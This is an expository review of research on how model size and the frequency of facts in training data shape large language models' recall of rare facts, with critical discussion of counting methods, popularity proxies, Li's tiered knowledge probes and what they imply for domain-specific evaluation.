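# Scale and memory for rare facts in large language models, and what it means for domain evaluation

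## What is meant by a rare fact, memorisation and scale

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its answers to factual questions are generally less accurate when the subject is obscure. Nearly every model can name the capital of France, but few can give the founding year of a small provincial museum. Larger models get more of the obscure questions right than smaller ones. Anyone measuring a model's knowledge of a specialised field needs to know how strong this effect is, what causes it and where it fails.

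Larger models tend to answer more factual questions correctly, but the gain depends on how obscure the facts are. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put some 1,300 factual questions to language models and compared the scores of 93 whose size is public. Each tenfold increase in size went with about 15.9 percentage points more correct answers, averaged over seven levels of obscurity. The gain was about 7 points on the easiest questions, which small models already answer, about 30 on the fourth level, and about 2 on the most obscure, which even the best models mostly miss. Li's selection of questions also favours an effect of size, because Li dropped the roughly 15 per cent of candidates on which a smaller reference model succeeded and a larger one failed. The strength of the effect therefore depends on what counts as rare, what counts as remembering and which quantity is called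 scale, and researchers use all of these words in more than one way.

### From training text to an answer

Developers begin building a language model with a long stage called pre-training. They collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example that outsiders can inspect in full. The team turned the English Wikipedia into 3.6 billion tokens and trained models of 170 million, 600 million and one billion parameters on it, for one to six passes over the text, called epochs. The largest model in Li's comparison, by contrast, has 1.6 trillion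 parameters.

A trained model retains its training text only through the text's effect on its parameters, which Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) call implicit memory in *The AI Hippocampus*. In a closed-book test, a term introduced in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), the model receives only the question and must answer it from its parameters, without search. In an open-book test, it also receives a passage that contains the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two tests on one series of models. Closed-book accuracy rose with model size, and every model improved sharply when given the passage. On average, the improvement shrank as the models grew, as one would expect if the larger ones already held more of the answers.

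Closed-book answers depend on what the training text contains. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymised text, using LAMA, a set of factual sentences with a blank to fill. Adding parameters helped little when the training text contained few facts. Between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 12.5 to 34.7 per cent for the models trained on ordinary text, but only from 0.7 to 3.9 per cent for those trained on anonymised text.

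### Facts and the long tail

A fact is a link between a subject and an object that a model cannot derive and so must store. Researchers usually write the link as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives an encyclopedic example: Tokyo, capital-of, Japan. *ECKGBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of shopping knowledge, takes its triples from the online marketplace Taobao. One of them links a leather case to heat insulation through the relation "need".

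The most important condition in this definition is that a model cannot derive the link. Li's example is the starting year of Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university, which began in 2014. General knowledge might narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025. That still leaves about 500 candidates, and picking one takes about nine bits of information (nine yes-or-no answers), which the model has to store. Birthdays also meet the condition, since nothing else about a person determines the date. Many commerce triples have the form of a fact but only partly meet the condition. In another triple from Taobao, cloud white resembles milk white, which anyone could work out from the words. By contrast, the year a manufacturer launched a particular kettle fully meets the condition.

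Some facts appear in text constantly and others almost never. Under Zipf's law, the usual description of this imbalance, the k-th most common item appears about 1/k as often as the most common one. The table applies the law to an imaginary list of one million items in which the most common item appears a million times.

| Rank of item | Mentions | Share of all mentions, from the top down to this rank |
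|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

The top thousand items, a tenth of one per cent of the list, account for just over half of all mentions. The 900,000 items ranked below 100,000 have fewer than ten mentions each and together account for 16 per cent. They form the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in the training data.

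Real training text mentions some things far more often than others. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted the names of 215 countries and territories in the text used to train OLMo 2, a family of openly documented models. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Luxembourg is rare only compared with China, while some facts may be mentioned only a handful of times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the share of arbitrary facts that occur exactly once in the training data to derive a lower bound on how often a pre-trained model will answer questions about arbitrary facts falsely.

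No agreed threshold separates rare from common. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no single definition in the literature they surveyed, and their own covers little-documented languages and poorly recorded history as well as obscure names and specialist expertise. Strictly, a fact's frequency is the number of training documents that state it, but studies often use a stand-in for that count. The choice of stand-in matters, since *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between how often a name occurs in the database Wikidata and in a training corpus. Specialised fields add another difficulty, because a term that every trader uses daily may hardly appear in general text.

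### Copying, restating and guessing

Memorisation means storing particular content from training, but researchers use the word for different abilities. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a training passage word for word, from factual memorisation, where it gives the content in other words. They test the first by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it outputs the exact remainder. They test the second by asking about facts that appeared in its training data only inside documents. A language model generated these documents about invented events, so earlier training could not supply the answers. The conditions that led to word-for-word copying did not necessarily lead to correct answers. Training on bare structured lists of the facts helped question answering least,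 and varied documents worked better.

According to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the passages that models copy verbatim are not long-tail text. The link researchers have found between larger models and more verbatim copying is therefore not good evidence about rare facts.

A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may answer "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues examined a widely used set of 1,209 statements that the model GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on such cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too little known for memorisation to be likely. Chan and colleagues found another shortcut in small models early in training. Asked which of two countries is larger,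 the models tended to pick the one they had seen mentioned more often. This is right fairly often, because large countries attract more mentions.

It is especially hard to tell whether a model remembers a fact or guesses it when the question is about a product, because the product's name often includes its maker's. For example, the LAMA benchmark asks who produces the Fiat Multipla. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, deleted every LAMA question whose answer appears in the subject's name, which removed 81 per cent of the questions about manufacturers. They then also deleted questions in which a person's name hints at the answer. Together, the two deletions lowered the score of the early language model BERT from 29.2 to 20.2 per cent.

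A product's function can be just as easy to guess. One question in the test by Liu and colleagues asks for which product rapid heating is very important: a microwave oven, a flashlight, an electric fan or a speaker. A model could get the same score by completing a sentence it has seen on a product page, by restating what many descriptions of microwave ovens have in common, or by ruling out three devices that nobody buys for their heat. Elimination also draws on stored content about what flashlights and fans do, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, acknowledges that no clear boundary separates memorisation from generalisation. A test of long-tail knowledge doesn't need to settle that boundary, because it only matters whether the answer requires content that is rare in the training data. The microwave question requires only very common content. A question with an uninformative product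 name and plausible wrong options would come closer to testing a rare fact. Even then, a wrong answer would not prove that the fact is missing, since *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy varies with which of an entity's names the question uses.

### Parameters, data and compute

According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, memorisation shows most strongly in factual question answering, and the effect grows with model size. Scale usually means the number of parameters in a model, but researchers also use the word for the amount of training data and for compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

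The three usually rise together. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed, so a model ten times larger costs about ten times as much to train on the same text. Raising one quantity alone also brings diminishing returns. An early formula, which Jia and colleagues reproduce, gives a model's prediction error as

$$L = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

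where N is the number of parameters, S the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are constants. The error is a sum. Once enough steps have made the right-hand term small, further steps gain almost nothing and only a larger model reduces the error much. With too few steps, a larger model leaves the right-hand term untouched. Developers therefore enlarge the model and the training run together.

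As a result, we often cannot tell from comparing a small model with a large one which of the quantities made the difference. The Wikipedia models of Gottesman and colleagues show how much data can matter when size barely changes. They answered 7.4 per cent of a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, while the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose training text was about a thousand times longer, answered 13.9 per cent. Gottesman and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to rare facts. The two sets of training text also differ in kind, so length alone may not explain the gap. Comparisons within a model family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trains by the same recipe on largely the same data, better isolate the effect of parameters.

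Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so their size can be measured by total or active parameters. Li found that the total predicted factual accuracy better, accounting for 67 per cent of the variation between such models, against 41 per cent for the active count. This fits the idea that facts are spread over all the parameters, including those unused for most tokens.

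### Testing one field

Domain evaluation tests a model's knowledge or skill in one field, such as commerce, medicine or law, to expose weaknesses hidden by the average score on a general test. Badhe and colleagues describe legal studies in which models do well on standardised bar examination questions but invent answers about local statutes and rarely cited cases. Knowledge and skill are hard to separate in these tests. In a medical study from the same survey, openly available models missed about 60 per cent of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. They may have lacked knowledge of the diseases, reasoned poorly from the signs, or both.

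In commerce, Liu and colleagues tested twelve models and found that larger ones did better. They attributed this to memory, reasoning that a large model can process a concept several times during pre-training and retain it even if it is rare in the text.

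## How often a fact appears in the training data

Testing Liu and colleagues' explanation requires knowing how rare each concept is in the training text. Researchers can't count exactly how many documents state a fact, because a text can state the same fact in many ways and most developers keep their training text secret. Instead, they approximate the count in open training text or use an easier measure, such as the number of people who viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

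### Counting documents that name both entities

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the first large counts of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They relied on an earlier finding that a text that names both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact as well. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted a document as relevant if it named both Dante and Florence.

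The team first ran an entity linker over the training text. An entity linker is a program that finds names and matches each one to an entry in a database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" lead to the same entry. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and produced a list of the documents that name each entity. The team then ran the linker over two public sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, to find the main entity in each question and in its answer. When a question named several entities, they kept the one that most often appears alongside the answer. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it names both the question's main entity and the answer's.

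The count is only roughly right. The team drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, picked one relevant document at random for each, and read it. Of these documents, 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something useful but not the answer. Together they give the often-quoted precision of about 60 per cent. If only documents that state the fact qualify, the precision is 33 per cent, so a count of 30 represents roughly ten documents that contain the answer. The check did not measure how often the linker misses documents that state the fact. The team also discarded every question with a count of zero as a probable linking mistake, so its results leave out facts the training text never mentions.

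Later counts reduce some of these errors and add others. *NanoKnow* counts a document only if a language model has confirmed that it contains the answer, and closed-book accuracy still more than doubled from rarely to frequently stated answers. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* skips the linker and searches an 11-terabyte training text for every known name of an entity. A plain search for 100 entities took 20 hours, and a compressed index cut that to 20 minutes. Many names are ambiguous, so Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, had a language model remove aliases such as "us" for the United States before they counted. The search tool can also distort the result. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used a popular index that splits text into tokens by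 one model's rules, and some passages that were 64 tokens long for the model under study were only 46 tokens long in the index.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting only the documents that name the question's entity, or only those that name the answer's, which takes less computation. Across all questions, accuracy rose with both counts. Among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. A famous subject tends to have many well-documented facts, so its fame predicts accuracy on average, but not for a particular fact that hardly anyone has written down.

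### Accuracy follows the count

The main results come from two model families with public training text, BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). Each model saw four solved examples and then had to produce the exact answer to a closed-book question. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent of those with around 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. The pattern held for GPT-Neo and for Natural Questions. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so even a quiz made to be hard for people includes few questions about rare facts.

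Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts simply because questions about obscure things are harder. They scored one Natural Questions annotator against the other four and found that people, unlike the models, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The annotators had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so the result shows that the questions are clear and have findable answers, not that people remember obscure facts well. GPT-Neo's accuracy was also highest on the rare questions when it was given the paragraph containing the answer. The models therefore do poorly on rare questions in a closed-book test because they lack the content.

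To test cause and effect, the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus called C4. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on questions that originally had few, because the first model could hardly answer those either.

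The deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues is good evidence that models answer more questions correctly because the training data contains more relevant documents, but I have two reservations. First, the deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, and the model trained on the remaining text had 30 per cent fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse at everything. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the affected questions, but a generally weaker model would lose some accuracy on those too. The second reservation matters more for rare facts. Accuracy on these was already so low that deleting documents could hardly reduce it, so the causal link for rare facts is inferred from the results for common ones.

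### The 2023 extrapolation

Kandpal and colleagues then asked how large a model would have to be to answer the rare questions. For the questions in Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its number of parameters. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points to accuracy.

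Accuracy on rare facts rises slowly with model size. Extending the line to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained specifically for the task, gives a model of about a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) in the paper's introduction, but over a quintillion (10¹⁸) in the section that works through the figure. Both numbers are extrapolations from 2023. The BLOOM models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, or about two and a half tenfold steps. Reaching a quadrillion means extending the line by almost four more steps, and reaching a quintillion by almost seven. The family has only six sizes, with none between 7 and 176 billion, so the largest model strongly affects the slope. The estimate also assumes that larger models would train on the same text, with about as many passes over it. Other model families and question sets also gave straight lines, but the size at which they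 reached high accuracy varied.

Kandpal and colleagues expected little gain from enlarging the corpus by a moderate factor such as five, or from adding new sources, because independently collected corpora cover much the same facts. GPT-Neo scored higher than it did closed-book when the prompt included three Wikipedia paragraphs from a standard keyword search. The improvement held however many relevant training documents a question had, and was clearest for questions with few. The search was still a little worse at finding passages for those questions.

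### Frequency combined with specificity

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scaling* that a model will remember NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's, because the name Apple also appears in texts about fruit, phones and music, few of which concern where the company has its headquarters. A count of the documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact misses this difference because it treats all of those documents as equally informative. The paper's measure, Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI), is higher for facts that appear often and whose subject and object seldom appear apart.

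Let P(s) be the share of documents that name the subject, P(o) the share that name the object, and P(s,o) the share that name both. The first quantity is

$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\,\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

The fraction compares how often the two names meet with how often they would meet by chance. Suppose a tenth of all documents name both. If neither name ever appears without the other, the fraction is 10 and I is about 0.33. If the subject is in a fifth of all documents and the object in two fifths, the fraction is only 1.25 and I falls to about 0.03, even though the number of shared documents is the same. Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the result MI. The final step brings in the number of parameters, Φ:

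$$\mathrm{SMI}(s,o,\Phi) = \mathrm{MI}(s,o)^{\,1+\frac{1}{\log_2 \Phi}}$$

MI lies between 0 and 1, so raising it to an exponent above 1 lowers its value. The exponent is smaller for larger models, so their SMI is slightly higher and approaches MI as model size grows without limit.

The team tested the measure on 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, using 12,671 facts of 15 types, such as birthplaces and headquarters. They phrased each fact in 20 ways. For every model above one billion parameters, SMI predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.7. For Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model whose training text is public, the R² was 0.602 for the plain count of shared documents, 0.853 for MI and 0.856 for SMI.

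Almost all of the improvement therefore comes from specificity rather than size. For a fact with an MI of 0.5 and a model with one billion parameters, log₂ Φ is about 29.9, the exponent is 1.033, and SMI is 0.489. With 100 billion parameters, log₂ Φ is about 36.5, the exponent is 1.027, and SMI is 0.491. A hundredfold increase in parameters thus raises SMI by only 0.002. Actual accuracy changes far more with size. BLOOM-560M gave the right answer less than a fifth of the time on 89 per cent of the facts, compared with 66 per cent for BLOOM-176B.

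SMI can still fit well because Jiang and colleagues fit a separate line for each model. They report one R² per model and remark that adding log Φ to the plain count leaves R² unchanged, which is true only if Φ is the same for every point in the fit. Each line's slope and intercept absorb any effect of model size, so the R² values measure how well SMI ranks facts within one model. The paper proposes using SMI to forecast the accuracy of models that haven't been trained yet, but the R² values don't show that it can, because a forecast would need the slope and intercept in advance.

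The team also grouped facts with similar values and fitted the line to each group's mean accuracy, which hides most of the differences between individual facts. For single facts, the prediction of Pythia-12B's accuracy is typically off by about 27 percentage points with SMI and about 30 with the plain count, while the model scores below 20 per cent on three quarters of the facts.

Specificity matters for rare facts. Among the fifth of facts with the fewest shared documents, the plain count explained almost none of the variation for Pythia-12B (R² of 0.047), while SMI had an R² of 0.757. The paper gives the example of Csepel SC, a sports club in Budapest. Of the 398 documents that name the club, 172 also name the city, and the model tested gave the right answer 65.5 per cent of the time. Paris and Europe share 3.8 million documents, yet the model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe"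 only 4.3 per cent of the time, presumably because it preferred "France".

Neither case is a reliable test of memory. "France" is a correct answer that the scoring marks as wrong. Csepel is a Hungarian name, so a model that knows nothing about the club could still guess Budapest, just as a model might place Astrid Lindgren in Sweden by the sound of her name. Names that appear in few contexts often suggest a country, so part of SMI's success may come from models guessing.

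Jiang and colleagues also found that predicted accuracy levelled off at 53 to 63 per cent for the facts with the highest SMI, and they suggest that pre-training has a built-in ceiling. A simpler explanation, drawn from their appendix, is that the score averages over 20 phrasings, some of which are odd.

### Stand-ins when the training text is secret

Outsiders can't access the training text of the models that most people use. The closest substitute is to count how often a fact appears in another large corpus. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a smaller open collection of web pages. They had some reason to trust this method, since counts from five open corpora ranked TriviaQA questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). Li used document counts from Common Crawl, a public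 archive of the web, to define levels of obscurity.

Wikipedia page views are even easier to obtain, and many studies use them. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions from Wikidata facts, and ranked each question by the monthly views of its subject's page. They argued that linking names across billions of tokens requires heavy computation and is error-prone, and that counts in an open corpus may not match those in a private one. Page views also suit their purpose because a system can look them up from the question alone and decide whether to search before it answers.

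Accuracy on PopQA rose with page views, more strongly for larger models. The correlation was about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model tested and about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. But for questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of page views, because the subject's name often gives away the answer. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models do little better on rare facts. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters scored 16 per cent and the GPT-3 model 19 per cent. Kandpal and colleagues, who counted documents instead, found that accuracy on rare questions rose steadily with model size. The studies may disagree partly because they measure rarity differently. A subject's page views can be a poor guide to how many documents mention it or state a particular fact about it, such as a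 person's birthplace.

Mozafari and colleagues made the most direct check of whether Wikipedia page views track how often a name appears in training data. They counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train the open OLMo 3 models. From 5,000 entities of each of five types, they kept the 200 with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. The table gives the rank correlation between these counts and page views.

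| Type of entity | All 400 | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Places | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.70 |
| Organisations | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Works of art | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Products | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The correlations in the first column are high because the sample contains only the 200 rarest and 200 most common names, which almost any measure of fame can separate. Within the rarest group, page views are almost uncorrelated with how often a name occurs. Part of that drop is expected, because a correlation shrinks when the values cover a narrower range, but the narrower range doesn't explain all of it. When the researchers asked the larger OLMo model to pick the more popular of two names, its choices for the same rare entities correlated with the counts at 0.31 on average, so the counts still contain a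 signal among rare names, and page views miss most of it.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assigned to an entity's name. This supports using page views as a rough guide to what models are familiar with, although an average over all names can hide a weak correlation among the rare ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views with the number of times names occur in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and reports a rank correlation of only 0.35. Page views also change over time. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views at the end of 2024, when the training text ends, because a place such as Greenland can become much more popular afterwards.

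Where a field has its own catalogue, researchers can use its figures to measure popularity. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions for *Head-to-Tail* about films, books, academic life and general topics. They measured popularity by votes for films on IMDb, ratings for books on Goodreads and citations for papers. Where they had no such figures, they used the number of facts or works on record. They then sorted the entities by popularity and divided them into a head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In their example, twelve entities have scores of 8, 4, 2, 2 and eight 1s, so the first entity is the head, the next three are the torso and the remaining eight are the tail. On IMDb, the head has 767 titles and the tail has 7.5 million.

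GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered 40 per cent of the questions about head entities, 33 per cent about the torso and 19 per cent about the tail. Accuracy differed widely between fields. For films it was 59, 55 and 11 per cent for the head, torso and tail respectively. For books it was 23, 24 and 17 per cent, so Goodreads ratings barely predicted what GPT-4 knew. In academic topics it was only 16 per cent even for the head. "Head" means popular within one catalogue, and the best-known entries in a small field may appear less often in the training text than middling entries in a large one. Comparing tail accuracy in two fields therefore means comparing two different degrees of rarity.

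Sun and colleagues also reported that larger models were not automatically more accurate, because LLaMA scored 17.8 per cent with 65 billion parameters and 18.2 per cent with 33 billion. That pair is weak evidence, since the larger model has only about twice as many parameters. From 7 to 65 billion parameters, an almost tenfold increase, accuracy rose from 12.1 to 17.8 per cent.

Shared names can also cause errors, both in a model's answers and in counts of how often a fact appears. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The correct answer was Stuart Woods. A search of the training text for the title would count mentions of Palahniuk's novel as mentions of Woods's.

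Citation counts have a similar weakness. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) predicts how well models recall scholarly references from model size and the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a database of publications, and acknowledges that this is an indirect measure of the training text. Li, who sorted researchers by citations to set some of the harder questions, noticed that models could recognise one researcher but not another with a similar citation count. Models tended to know researchers with broad influence, but often not those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

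It is especially hard to estimate how often a product appears in the training data. In Mozafari and colleagues' comparison, page views tracked the counts least well overall for products, even though those products all had Wikidata entries. A kettle known mainly by its model number is unlikely to have a Wikipedia page. The number of customer ratings reflects how many people bought the kettle and chose to rate it. If most of the text about a best-selling kettle is on one marketplace whose pages the developer never collected, its ratings will suggest that it is common in the training data when it is actually rare.

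## Recall of rare facts across model sizes

Without a good count of how often a fact appears, a researcher can grade a question by how large a model must be to answer it. Li used web counts, page views and citations only to find questions of roughly the right obscurity, then graded each question using the answers of six models. The comparison includes 93 open models, which start at 135 million parameters and span about four orders of magnitude in size. Li revised the study in mid-2026 after outside criticism.

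### Seven tiers of questions

Li collected 1,400 questions, 200 for each of seven tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82 per cent of the questions it wrote fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty was requested. For the harder tiers, Li drew 557 questions from Wikidata, many about founding years, and 345 from records of computer scientists. The questions about scientists ask for their research subfield and for one paper, system, institution or co-author. An automated check later removed 89 ambiguous questions, many about researchers who share a name, leaving 1,311.

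Six "landmark" models of increasing size define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly and Qwen 2.5 with 7.6 billion does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer.

| Tier | Smallest landmark that answers | Example | Gain per tenfold step, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 7.2 |
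| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | Country of the mountain Tadekho Hill | 2.2 |

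The tiers are based on which facts these particular models recalled, so they don't exactly measure how obscure a fact is. The Battle of Hastings is well known, but it is in tier 3 because the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen did not give the correct date.

A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. Naming a scientist's subfield without any supporting detail earns half a point. A model's score is the plain average of its seven tier scores, and the line that best fits the 93 models is

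$$\text{score} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The line gives 24 per cent for a model with one billion parameters, 40 per cent for ten billion, 56 per cent for 100 billion and 72 per cent for a trillion. Its R² is 0.910, so size alone accounts for most of the differences between these models' scores.

The gain peaks in the middle tiers because accuracy on any one tier follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero until models are large enough to hold facts of that kind, climbs over a few tenfold increases in size, and levels off near 100 per cent. Each slope in the table comes from a straight line fitted to all 93 models, so it is steepest where the whole climb falls within the range of sizes tested. Most of the models are already near 100 per cent on tier 1, and few have risen much above zero on tier 6. Li's scores for Google's Gemma 3 family,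 given here in per cent, show this climb within one developer's models.

| Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 30 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 1 billion | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20.4 |
| 4 billion | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 | 33.0 |
| 12 billion | 97 | 94 | 48 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 40.0 |
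| 27 billion | 98 | 98 | 64 | 36 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 46.5 |

The average rises by 32 points over a hundredfold increase in size, or about 16 points per tenfold step. That matches the slope for all 93 models, so differences between developers are unlikely to have produced the overall trend.

Low scores on the hard tiers are weak evidence of what a model remembers. The smallest Gemma scored 17 per cent on tier 5 and 12 per cent on tier 7, more than the model a hundred times its size. Small Gemma models almost never decline to answer, and a lucky guess at a subfield earns half a point, so these scores probably reflect guessing more than memory. On tier 7, the median score across the 201 models that Li tested was about 8 per cent, and the best models scored only 22 to 28 per cent. Li accepts that some of this is luck and that nine of the questions were too easy for the tier.

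The headline figure of 15.9 points is the average of the seven gains, so it also depends on the mix of questions. The gain per tenfold step would be about 26 points on a test made only of questions from tiers 3 to 5, and about 6 on one limited to tiers 1, 6 and 7. A domain test therefore won't necessarily reproduce the 15.9, and a small gain may mean that its questions are too easy or too hard for the models being compared.

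### How much of the trend the test builds in

Li biased the test towards a size effect by dropping the questions that a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong. Some of these will have been bad questions, but others may have been good questions about facts that a small model happened to retain and a large one did not. A fair study of size would count those.

Only 15 per cent of the questions were dropped, which is some reassurance. If each landmark had answered at random with even odds, about 89 per cent would have been dropped, because 57 of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers break the order. The much lower figure suggests that the order mostly held before the questions were filtered, although a question that all or none of the landmarks could answer would keep the order in any case. Li also predicted each model's size from a line fitted to all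 the others, and R² hardly changed, at 0.907. This shows that the fit does not depend only on the landmarks, five of which are among the 93 models. The check doesn't test the choice of questions, because every model answered the same selected set.

The choice of models may also make the fit look stronger than it is. Li left out open models that refused pathologically often or that later training had damaged. In a separate analysis of 100 open models with known release dates, size alone gave an R² of 0.815 rather than 0.910. That is still a strong relation, but buyers also have to assess models like those Li excluded.

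Scoring affects the slope more. An early version of the study deducted a point for each wrong answer to discourage bluffing. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reran Li's code and found that it rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description. The rounding helped small models most because they bluff most. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 of the 345 about researchers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

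In reply, Li explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no review before publication. The revised version drops the penalty, so the rounding no longer matters. Deducting a full point for each wrong answer, without rounding, would raise the slope from 15.9 to 29.5 points per tenfold step and lower the R² to 0.830. The direction of the effect is the same under every scoring rule that Li tried, but its size in points depends partly on the rule.

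Refusals also affect scores, independently of model size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent, against 72.6 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On tier 5, the newer model declined 85 per cent of the questions and the older one 15 per cent. Li attributes most of the gap to a change in refusal policy rather than a loss of knowledge. This is plausible, but nobody can check it from the answers alone, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model has stored the fact.

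Many of the 93 open models lie some way off the line. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored like a model roughly four times as large, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion. When Li used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models, the 90 per cent interval ran from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only three of the open models have a trillion parameters or more, so estimates at that scale are even less certain. A threefold error in size corresponds to about 8 points of score, so if two models differ in size by less than a factor of three, the larger one may easily score lower.

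### Tests that did not select questions by size

*Predictable Confabulations* provides a check on Li's result because its topics were not selected based on which models succeeded. The researchers asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas. An automated service then searched publication databases for each reference. One of the researchers co-founded the service, but the others tested its accuracy, and in that test it never accepted a fabricated reference as real.

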